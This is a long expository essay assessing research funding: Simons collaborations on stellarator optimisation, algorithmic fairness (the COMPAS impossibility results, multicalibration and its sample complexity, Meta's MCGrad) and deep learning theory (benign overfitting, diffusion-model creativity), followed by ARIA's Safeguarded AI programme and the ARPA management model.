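Earlier theorists' work gave Landreman and Paul a number to minimize. The equations for the magnetic field were known, and Boozer and others had turned the vague aim of good confinement into a precise condition on the field's strength. A computer could measure how far any candidate field was from meeting that condition. An error of zero meant a perfect match, but a small error was nearly as useful. Anyone could also check the result independently by simulating particles in the finished field and counting how many escaped.

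Theoretical problems often lack at least one of these features. Members of the Many Electron Problem mostly had no exact answer to measure their errors against. Proving mirror symmetry for another class of spaces is progress, but nobody can say what fraction of the general conjecture remains. Members of It from Qubit had no way to measure how well they understood the inside of a black hole.

The size of the error measures how close a magnetic field comes to quasisymmetry, but only a proof can settle whether perfect quasisymmetry is possible. Landreman and Paul could not reduce the error to the limits of computer arithmetic, but this does not show that perfect quasisymmetry is impossible, and an even smaller error would not show that it exists. *Existence of weakly quasisymmetric magnetic fields without rotational transform* answers a related question about a weaker form of quasisymmetry,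 in fields without the twist that stellarators rely on.

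## Algorithmic fairness: a problem without agreed definitions

Computer scientists have not agreed on what makes an algorithm fair, whereas physicists had already agreed on what makes a good magnetic field, so stellarator designers could minimise a number. The foundation asks applicants for clearly defined initial goals, but the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, which Omer Reingold of Stanford University directs, had to include finding better definitions of fairness among its goals. The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) promises firm mathematical foundations and a "much clearer and widely accepted understanding" of the field.

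The grant began in January 2021 with 13 principal investigators and the usual $2 million a year, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021). Members include Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University and Guy Rothblum of the Weizmann Institute. The foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* announces a sixth meeting for February 2027, so the foundation has evidently renewed the grant after its first four years.

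### Why two reasonable tests conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the program's developer, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because an equation links the quantities they were measuring:

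FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the test misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without it whom the test flags.

Suppose a test is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 80% of its flags are correct and it misses 20% of the people with the outcome. If half of the first group have the outcome, the test catches 400 of those 500. Since these are 80% of its flags, it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 20%. If a fifth of the second group have the outcome, the test catches 160 of those 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 5%. Wrongly flagging 160 of the 800 would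 raise that rate to 20%, but then only half of the flags in that group would be correct.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if the program had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, these base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. They also wanted people without the outcome to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people with the outcome to have the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate,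 so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

The left-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They deliberately gave no advice on which condition to drop.

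### Calibration for many groups

In 2018 a conference speaker listed 21 definitions of fairness. Reingold told the Simons Foundation that the field needed all of them, just as cryptographers need many notions of secrecy, but that they were mostly isolated from one another. He wanted to connect them into families, so that a result about one definition would help explain others.

The family that has grown most comes from multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Reingold, Rothblum and a colleague introduced in 2018, before the grant. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 patients a risk score of 0.3, and 300 of them fall ill. The score is calibrated overall. But if 200 of the patients are older and half of those fall ill, the score is much too low for them, and it is slightly too high for the other 800, of whom a quarter fall ill. Multicalibration requires the scores to be right within every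 group on a long list, including groups that overlap:

max over groups g of Σ |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y)]| ≤ ε

The sum runs over all possible scores v. X is what the hospital knows about a patient, p(X) is the patient's score, and Y is 1 if the patient falls ill and 0 otherwise. The function g is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If the 1,000 patients are the whole population, the error for older patients is 0.2 × |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.04.

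To repair the scores, an algorithm looks for a group and a score where the average is wrong, corrects it and repeats. Correcting one group can create an error in an overlapping group, but each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process eventually stops.

Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration, so the impossibility theorem still applies, and groups with different base rates will usually have different false positive rates. But the requirements for different groups never conflict, because the true probabilities, given what the hospital knows, satisfy all of them.

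The formula also weights each error by the size of the group. If ε is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population gets no protection, because its weighted error would stay below 0.01 even if every score in it were wrong. Protecting small minorities requires a much smaller ε, which takes far more data.

### Predictions that pass for reality

A tumour either spreads or does not, so it is unclear what a 30% chance of spreading means for one patient. The Simons Foundation's public lecture notice, *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*, raises this question. Cynthia Dwork of Harvard and her colleagues had offered an answer in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), posted two months before the grant began.

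They compare what really happened to people with simulated outcomes, which come from tossing a coin weighted according to each prediction. A predictor passes if no test on a chosen list can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones. For each test, let a(x, v) be how much more often it answers "real" when a person with features x and prediction v has the outcome than when the person does not. The predictor passes if, for every test,

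|E[a(X, p(X)) · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε.

If the test only checks whether an older patient has a score of 0.3, the left-hand side is the calibration error for older patients at that score. Multicalibration is therefore a special case. Dwork and her colleagues defined four levels of strictness. Tests at the lowest level do not use the predictions. Tests at the second level use the prediction for the person being tested, those at the third use predictions for anybody, and those at the fourth use the predictor's code.

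Omniprediction, which Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets people who weigh errors differently base their decisions on the same predictions. Suppose one clinic considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and another considers them equally bad. The first should treat patients whose risk is above 20%, and the second those whose risk is above 50%. Developers would normally train a separate model for each clinic. An omnipredictor gives both clinics the same predictions, and each clinic's losses are almost as low as they would be with the best model for that clinic from a chosen class. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated on suitable groups is also an omnipredictor.

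### The price in data and computing

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), by Natalie Collina and colleagues, proves that about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration in the worst case. The 2018 algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷. Ordinary calibration, which a predictor can achieve by giving everyone the overall average, needs about 1/ε². The 1/ε³ requirement applies when the list of groups grows as ε shrinks, while 1/ε² is enough for a short, fixed list.

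Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show where the extra factor of 1/ε comes from. Their method needs about log(N)/ε² examples to pass N tests. Multicalibration adds up errors over roughly 1/ε possible scores, and each error can be positive or negative, so there are about 2^(1/ε) combinations of signs to test. The logarithm of that number is about 1/ε, which raises the number of examples needed from about 1/ε² to 1/ε³. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

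| Property | Guarantee | Examples needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Scores are right on average | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration | Scores are right within every listed group | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Outcome indistinguishability | No listed test can tell predictions from reality | log(N)/ε² | 10,000 × log(N) |
| Omniprediction | Decisions are nearly the best possible for every listed set of costs | C/ε², where C grows with the range of costs and competing models | 10,000 × C |

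Multicalibration is a stronger condition than omniprediction requires. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) argues that even calibrated multiaccuracy, a weaker property that researchers had used as a shortcut, is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction.

Until 2026, the methods that needed the least data also produced random predictions, so two identical patients could receive different scores, which is awkward for a definition of fairness. Making all the random choices in advance and keeping the results can make the predictions less calibrated. Suppose half of the population never has the outcome and the other half always does. A predictor that gives people in the first half a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second half, is perfectly calibrated. But if everyone within each half must receive the same score, chosen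 from those two, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth solved this by first estimating the true rate for each type of person. The predictor can choose only scores close to that estimate, which is precise for common types and rough for rare ones. Fixing the coin tosses then does little harm, because the scores for common types have little randomness left and each rare type affects few people. Their fixed predictor needs about 1/ε³ examples, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for earlier ones.

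Checking every group that a small decision tree could describe would also take a hospital too much computing time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches for badly served groups with an ordinary training routine. It needs about d/ε³ examples, where d measures how varied the groups are. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ examples.

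Okoroafor also found that checking a predictor can be harder than building one. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, then for some collections of groups no efficient algorithm can even approximate the multicalibration error of a predictor that someone else has trained. This would make it hard for a regulator to inspect a company's model. The regulator might do better to require swap multicalibration, a stricter version that is easier to check.

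### Hospitals and Meta

The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022* describes how Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, has used multicalibration. Its researchers found that widely used risk scores for heart disease and bone fractures were right on average but wrong for many subgroups, and they corrected the scores. Early in the pandemic, before they had data on individual Israeli patients, they built a model of COVID-19 risk using group statistics from China. Clalit used the model to warn people at high risk, decide whom to test first and guide treatment.

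That model dates from before the grant, so it is evidence for the definition more than for the collaboration. There is better evidence that the grant influenced Clalit's internal rules for adopting AI tools. Ran Balicer of the Clalit Research Institute said the collaboration's work and annual meetings had heavily influenced those rules, according to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. He was speaking as a guest at one of those meetings, but the rules he described were already in use.

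The largest deployment of multicalibration is at Meta. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that companies had rarely used multicalibration because they had to list the groups, the methods were slow and the corrections could make a model worse. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's own predictions to find groups with inaccurate scores. It then repeats this with the corrected predictions until accuracy on separate data stops improving.

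Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live trials, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. On a separate platform, it improved log loss, a standard measure of accuracy, for 88.7% of more than 120 models. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the smallest correction in T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, with a matching bound on the error in the training data.

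This is impressive uptake for an idea from theoretical computer science, though some of it has little to do with fairness. Tax and colleagues note that some users want better predictions overall, without having a particular group to protect.

### Is this what people mean by fairness?

Chouldechova wrote in 2017 that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The Santa Fe Institute's *Can algorithms bend toward justice* reports a similar view from a working group on the subject. Computer scientists' precise notion of fairness helps them analyse algorithms but is often too narrow to cover what lawyers, philosophers and the general public mean by justice.

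Chouldechova later studied how families and others affected by child welfare systems view the algorithms used in them. In a lecture at the Simons Foundation, she distinguished demands for procedural, informational, distributive and interpersonal justice. Multicalibration addresses none of these directly. An agency may give a parent an accurate risk score without explaining it, letting the parent challenge it or treating the parent with respect.

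The recorded outcome can also be a problem. COMPAS predicts arrests, and if the police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct, even a perfectly multicalibrated score will reproduce the difference. Banks have a related problem, because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Ligett has shown that a bank may benefit from making some loans that look risky to find out whether the borrowers repay.

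Speakers invited by the collaboration raised several objections. At the first annual meeting, Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech asked when it is legitimate to predict from a variable that merely correlates with the outcome, and who should decide. Barocas pointed out in another lecture at the foundation, *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?*, that it is far from clear what makes a variable a proxy. According to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann questioned why a few companies should set the agenda for AI. The organisers also conceded in 2022 that "no model or definition can fully capture such complexities" and that partial solutions might legitimise discrimination.

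Theorists reply that vague arguments are worse. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari, Roth and colleagues complained that rhetoric too often replaced careful analysis. They distinguished at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible. Ligett sees the theorist's job as showing decision-makers the trade-offs. The COMPAS dispute supports this view. ProPublica and Northpointe could have argued indefinitely about whether the program was biased, but the mathematics showed that they were using different standards that no program could meet at the same time. According to Kleinberg, the result has since appeared in policy briefs and legislative testimony.

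The reply is a good answer to someone who wants every statistical standard met at once, but a much weaker one to a parent who wants a hearing, because no property of the scores can provide a hearing.

### More definitions, better connected

Reingold said in 2021 that researchers had added more definitions since the list of 21, and researchers in and around the collaboration have since added others, including swap multicalibration, panprediction (omniprediction for separate groups) and higher-order calibration. These definitions are much better connected than the old ones. Theorists know which of them imply which others and, increasingly, what achieving each one requires. Charlotte Peale of Stanford presented another link at the February 2026 meeting, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. How well a model is multicalibrated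 determines how well it can predict its own errors compared with a separate model trained to predict them.

Reingold therefore has one of the families of definitions he wanted, and it concerns accuracy. The original dispute was between calibration and equal error rates, and a theorem about multicalibration cannot settle which a court should prefer. There is also little sign that lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists now agree on what fairness means.

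It is also uncertain how much the grant contributed. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability both predate the grant, and the Sloan Foundation's *Harvard University* (2020) records a separate award of $995,133 to Dwork for work on multicalibration. The collaboration probably helped most by keeping its members in contact. They hold weekly seminars and monthly investigator meetings, according to the Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, and Reingold attributes the growth of the theory to their close collaboration.

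The broad theme also allowed research less closely connected to fairness. Reingold's 2024 survey of the collaboration's work included Huijia Lin's breakthrough in program obfuscation, which makes software unreadable while keeping it working. In a 2026 talk, Collina described a doctor who consults AI models from several companies, each with its own interests. If some weighted mix of the companies' interests matches the doctor's, competition between the companies can serve the doctor as well as a perfectly aligned model would.

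In 2021 the Simons Foundation planned to judge the collaboration by its published papers and the growth of its research community. The collaboration can do well on both measures without achieving the "widely accepted understanding" in its original aims. But progress became easy to measure once the members had chosen a definition. The data needed for multicalibration fell from 1/ε⁷ to 1/ε³ in eight years, and Collina and her colleagues proved that it cannot fall further.

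## Deep learning theory: the collaborations closest to AI alignment

Multicalibration works on any predictor, but two other Simons-funded programmes try to explain how one kind, the deep neural network, works internally. A deep neural network passes data through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until the output fits a set of examples. Nearly all of today's AI systems are deep neural networks, and engineers found most of the methods for training them by trial and error. These programmes come closest to alignment theory because a good explanation of why the networks work might also help people judge whether a network will do what they want.

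### A programme shared with the government

NSF (2020) invited proposals for a joint programme with the Simons Foundation on the mathematical and scientific foundations of deep learning. Each funder offered up to $10 million towards two five-year projects. Each team could therefore spend up to $2 million a year, as in a Simons Collaboration, but the other terms differed. NSF described this as a one-time call. Applicants had to prepare half of the budget under NSF's rules and half under the foundation's, and submit a plan for evaluating their own progress. Each team had to include mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and theoretical computer scientists.

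The two winning teams received $10 million each, NSF announced that August. Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, directed one of them, with 11 investigators, from September 2020 to August 2025. According to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*, the team started from three hypotheses: that having more parameters than necessary makes a network easier to train, that training favours solutions that predict well even when they fit the data exactly, and that depth lets a network build complicated representations out of simple ones.

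René Vidal, then at Johns Hopkins University, directed the other team, THEORINET. Its 16 investigators had a broader plan. They would analyse properties such as robustness and fairness, design training methods with guarantees, look for better architectures, and study representations of data that carry over from one task to another.

### Benign overfitting

Statistics textbooks warn against fitting training data too closely, because a model that reproduces every example exactly, errors included, should predict new cases badly. But in *Some Thoughts on Teaching Machine Learning post-ChatGPT*, Misha Belkin, an investigator on Bartlett's team, recalls that by about 2015 practitioners were routinely using models with more parameters than training examples, and that an exact fit was mostly fine. He found it hard to go on teaching the old rules. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* attributes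 the end of earlier optimism to a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that networks can fit even random labels. A network that can memorise random labels is so flexible that limited flexibility cannot explain why it predicts well on real data.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) identifies when an exact fit does no harm in a much simpler model. Linear regression multiplies each feature of an example by a coefficient and adds up the results. With more features than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The paper studies the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

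Suppose a model has 100 training examples. One strong feature, with variance 1, determines the true answer, and 10,000 weak features, each with variance 0.001, are irrelevant. The labels contain random errors of typical size 1. On any example, the squares of the weak features add up to about 10. If one label is too high by 1, the model can reproduce the error by adding a tenth of that example's weak features to its coefficients, which raises the prediction there by 0.1 × 10 = 1. On a new example the weak features have unrelated signs, so the effects nearly cancel and the prediction typically moves by only 0.01. A hundred such errors, some positive and some negative, typically move it by 0.1. This adds about 0.01 to the squared error, compared with 1 from the label noise.

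In general, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data in independent directions, n the number of examples and σ² the variance of the noise. Apart from constant factors, fitting the noise costs

σ² × (k/n + n/R), where R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

Here k, the number of strong directions, is the smallest number for which the total remaining variance, divided by the largest remaining variance, is at least a constant multiple of n. R is roughly the number of weak directions, and exactly that number if they all have the same variance. In the example, the bracket is 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. With only 200 weak features, the second term alone would be 0.5.

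The overfitting is benign if, as the number of examples grows:

- k/n goes to zero, so there are few strong directions for the number of examples.
- n/R goes to zero, so there are far more weak directions than examples.
- the total variance, divided by λ₁ and by n, goes to zero.

The last condition keeps the weak features from absorbing the true pattern along with the noise. In the example, the total variance is 11, and the model underestimates the strong feature's coefficient by about 9%. If each weak feature had variance 0.1 instead, the model would underestimate the coefficient by about 91%.

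These conditions can be hard to meet. With infinitely many features whose variances fall as 1/(k^α (log(k+1))^β), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. It is benign for many more patterns of variance when the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

The theorem is about linear models, and Bartlett and colleagues said that it does not directly apply to deep networks. Even very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training, violate one of its assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues posted the theorem more than a year before the NSF–Simons grant began, and traced the puzzle to a 2017 programme at the Simons Institute, so the theorem was one of the reasons for the grant. During the grant, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the analysis of linear models to other ways of measuring the size of their coefficients.

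### What five years produced

Bartlett reported the most direct progress from linear models towards deep ones at the programme's fifth-year meeting, according to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*. He and his colleagues showed that, for a broad family of deep networks that sort examples into classes, training eventually brings the parameters into proportions that satisfy the basic conditions for the largest possible margin, the gap by which the network gets its training examples right. But convergence is logarithmic. If the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t, the distance left after a thousand steps takes until step one million to halve. Real training stops long before convergence, and Bartlett described cases in which stopping early gives better predictions than the final solution.

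Vidal's results on robustness also depend on strong assumptions. Tiny deliberate changes to an input can fool many networks. He showed how to change the calculation inside each unit so that a network provably resists these changes without losing accuracy, but only for two-layer networks and unusually tidy data.

Some of the work gave engineers advice they could use. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts a large trained model with little computation by training two small matrices. Bin Yu, of Bartlett's team, used the theory of very wide networks, together with experiments, to show that one matrix should learn much faster than the other, and that starting a particular one at zero generally works better. She presented these results at the fourth-year meeting, described in the Simons Foundation's *2024 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*.

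The hypothesis about depth was further from being resolved. At the same meeting, Elchanan Mossel said that theorists still needed natural models of data for which depth is provably necessary, and he presented attempts to prove that it is necessary for data with a tree structure. Belkin talked about grokking, in which a network that has already memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. He had reproduced it in an algorithm that is not a neural network, which suggests that the cause is not specific to neural networks. But he wrote in his abstract that "we are still far from understanding" how two-layer networks learn fairly simple problems such as modular arithmetic.

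The programme therefore ended with precise theorems about simplified networks and a few recipes for large ones. NSF has continued the subject in a programme called SCALE MoDL, and lists its own directorates as sponsors, but not the Simons Foundation.

### The Physics of Learning collaboration

The foundation's next effort was an ordinary Simons Collaboration. Surya Ganguli of Stanford University directs the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. It was due to start in September 2025 and run for four years, according to EPFL, a Swiss university with members on the team. The 17 investigators include Yann LeCun of New York University, Lenka Zdeborová of EPFL and Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard. The grant is the usual $2 million a year, so an equal share of the direct costs would be about $98,000 a year per investigator.

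Members of the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation plan to study AI as a complex physical system. Physicists have laws that describe a gas without following every molecule, and the team hopes to find similar laws for neural networks. They want to know how the structure of data, the design of the network and the course of training combine to produce a model's abilities and what the collaboration calls "its mysterious failures". They divide the work into how networks learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine.

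Abstracts for the September 2026 meeting give an idea of the first year's work. Language models improve by a power law as their training data grow, but no theory could predict the exponent for a modern model. Matthieu Wyart was to present the first theory that can, for cases where data are the limiting factor. Michael Douglas described simple models, solvable with pencil and paper, that show when a longer chain of reasoning helps and when it hurts. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* also announces a talk by Pehlevan on making training cheaper and more predictable, and on industry's adoption of some of these ideas.

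### Why image generators do not just copy

Ganguli's best-known recent result in this area predates the grant by nine months. It concerns diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that adds noise to training images until only noise is left. To make a picture, the model starts with noise and removes a little at a time. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) asked why these pictures are ever new, since a model that achieved its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images.

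Let I(x) be the current value of pixel x, and Tᵢ(x) its value in training image i. At each step, the ideal model pulls the pixel in proportion to

Σ Wᵢ × [a Tᵢ(x) − I(x)].

The number a scales the training images to the current noise level, and Wᵢ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as image i. As the picture moves towards one training image, that image's probability rises and its pull gets stronger, so the process ends in an exact copy of that image.

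Kamb and Ganguli looked for what stops real models from reaching this ideal. They studied convolutional networks, which have two built-in limits. Each output pixel depends only on the patch of the picture around it, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. The best possible model within these limits has nearly the same formula, but Wᵢ now depends on the patch around each pixel, and the sum includes patches from every position in every training image. Different images therefore influence different parts of the picture, and the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. If any of 10 patches could go in each of 16 places, there would be 10¹⁶ mosaics. Many of these wouldn't fit together, but the number of possible pictures still grows exponentially.

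The formula produces images without any training, after one adjustment to set the patch size at each stage. Kamb and Ganguli compared its images with those of trained networks, image by image. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² (1 is a perfect match) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching type of network. The theory also explains a well-known fault, pictures of people or animals with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, the patches are so small that the model adds detail to one part of a body without using information from the rest.

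The match is weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Their median r² on one image set fell to about 0.77, and attention seemed to turn the mosaics into coherent objects. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) examines the mechanism and whether a more general description could replace the full training data with a few numbers.

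### Has theory kept pace?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the optimistic case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, citing solvable models, simple empirical laws, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. Their best practical example is a rule for scaling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. With this rule, engineers can tune the rate on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one. They also argue that successful deep learning is recent, that experiments on it are unusually cheap, and that major sciences have taken decades to develop. Kamb is one of the authors, who name Ganguli's collaboration among the organisations that hold their field together, so this is partly an assessment by insiders. Still, they concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that the mysteries may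 be deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago.

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that the theory has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers could have found the learning-rate rule by experiment or from a toy model. Engineers had told him that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models. According to him, all but three or four groups in the independent AI safety community had long since given up on it. One reader suggested that if good theories of learning explain so little about the best models, the complexity may lie in the data, and researchers need a theory of the data. A few days later, after more reading, LawrenceC wrote in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that parts of the work on very wide and very deep networks were more interesting than he had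 thought.

The sceptics seem right about today's largest models, because both programmes' clearest results are about linear regression, two-layer networks or small image generators, while engineers now build systems that carry out long tasks. But the complaint that theory only explains known facts is unfair to Kamb and Ganguli's formula, which predicts individual images. Pehlevan's report of industrial use also suggests that theory has been more useful in practice than LawrenceC's engineers acknowledged.

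### Behaving as intended

Neither programme lists alignment as an aim. NSF's 2020 call listed interpretability, reliability, stability, validation and fairness as critical issues. The THEORINET team wanted to know whether predictions "satisfy certain desired properties". Penn Engineering's *Penn researchers join NSF Simons Foundation collaboration* cited the growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions as the reason for the work. Ganguli's team hopes for "more robust AI". Jacob Steinhardt, a THEORINET investigator, is well known for AI safety research, but he did not speak at either of the last two annual meetings.

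These aims overlap with alignment where someone has already specified the desired property. For example, a theorist can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer. Specifying what an assistant should do in a situation its developers never imagined is much harder, and neither programme set out to do that.

The closest either collaboration came to alignment was probably Nathan Srebro's 2025 talk on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one and outperforms it. Alignment researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Srebro and his colleagues proved that it can happen even in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student has many more units than the teacher, and outperforms it if the student's training stops early enough. They also proved limits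 on how much better the student can do. But success here means predicting more accurately, so the theorem does not cover a model that understands what its human supervisors want and does something else.

Benign overfitting shows why accuracy is a limited guide. The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. If each of the 10,000 weak features in the example became ten times as large after training, the previously harmless extra error would grow a hundredfold and be as large as the noise. Tests on data like the training data would not have revealed this risk, because the model's mistakes were in features that barely mattered there.

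Individual researchers, both inside and outside the collaborations, make the stronger claims about safety. According to Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), Belkin has argued that a mathematical understanding of modern AI is achievable and necessary for building safe systems. Simon and colleagues expect theory to help regulators describe what they regulate. They also think it could give a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes.

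*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a more specific connection to alignment. Most alignment techniques change the training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour, so developers need to know how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines what the network does in new situations. Ganguli's team studies the first question. Yasaman Bahri, for example, has looked at how simple statistics of word pairs shape a language model's internal representations. But none of the eight talks announced for the 2026 meeting was about alignment, so this application is still a proposal from outside the team.

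LawrenceC's objection applies to that proposal too. A theory of how networks learn on average would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, and he saw no hope of using it for rigorous auditing. It could still help developers choose training data that make bad behaviour less likely, but they would have to examine the finished model to find out whether it is safe to release.

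## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: similar research under a programme manager

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used the ARPA model to fund mathematics aimed at making AI safe, which neither of the deep learning programmes set out to do. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began as a plan by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who became its first programme manager. Research started in mid-2024. By May 2026 ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts, redirected another and put someone else in charge.

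### How the ARPA model works

An agency of this kind hires a programme manager from a university or a company, typically for three to five years. (ARIA and ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, call the job "programme director".) The manager first writes a thesis, identifying something nobody can yet do, explaining why it may now be possible and dividing the work into parts. The agency then advertises for teams to do each part. Outside experts comment on the proposals, but the manager decides, and may choose a proposal that fills a gap over a stronger one that repeats work already under way.

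The manager and each team then agree on a budget and milestones. They usually review progress every few months. If a team is doing badly, the manager can cut its budget, give it a different problem or end its contract, and can spend the money elsewhere.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney recommended the ARPA model for research with a practical mission, in fields where the existing mix of companies and grants is failing to develop good ideas. Technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they mature, and the model suits those near the bottom of this S-shaped curve. It is a poor fit for research without a practical goal and for mature technologies that companies would pay to improve anyway.

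### What ARPA-E's records show

Two of these authors also studied how managers at ARPA-E use their powers. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to track changes in projects' budgets and timelines. Managers made such changes often, especially to timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size.

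The two groups were of similar size, so the difference suggests that managers were cutting the weaker projects. But a cut can also disrupt a project that would have done well, and this comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations. The managers did have regular information to act on, since the data described in Kearney's dissertation, *Essays on managing innovation*, include quarterly performance reviews.

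Suppose an agency starts ten three-year projects that each cost £1 million a year. If the manager ends five after a year, the agency saves £10 million, enough for three more full-length projects. Stopping early is worthwhile only if the manager can tell after one year which five to end. An engineer can measure whether a battery is getting better, but a manager can learn much less from a year without a theorem. The mathematicians who settled the cubic fourfold problem went several years without a formula they needed.

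In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney compared the projects that ARPA-E's managers selected with those that traditional peer review would have chosen. Managers were more willing to fund proposals that divided the experts. A proposal that gets three out of five from every reviewer has the same average as one that gets two fives and two ones, but a manager can decide that the second is the better gamble. Managers also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called "creative". Neither preference significantly reduced short-term performance.

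There is less evidence about long-term results. Goldstein told Physics Today that start-ups with ARPA-E awards patented at twice the rate after their award, even after accounting for other known influences. Patents don't show that anybody uses the inventions, however. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) listed the managers' authority and their active management of projects among the agency's three defining features, but concluded only that these had the "potential" to help it achieve its mission.

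### Checking an AI against a model of the world

Developers mostly judge an AI system's safety by testing it. They measure how often it answers a set of questions unsafely, or ask skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that finding no problems in such tests gives little confidence, because users will put the system in situations that nobody tried. He wanted a proven limit on the probability of harm across a whole range of conditions.

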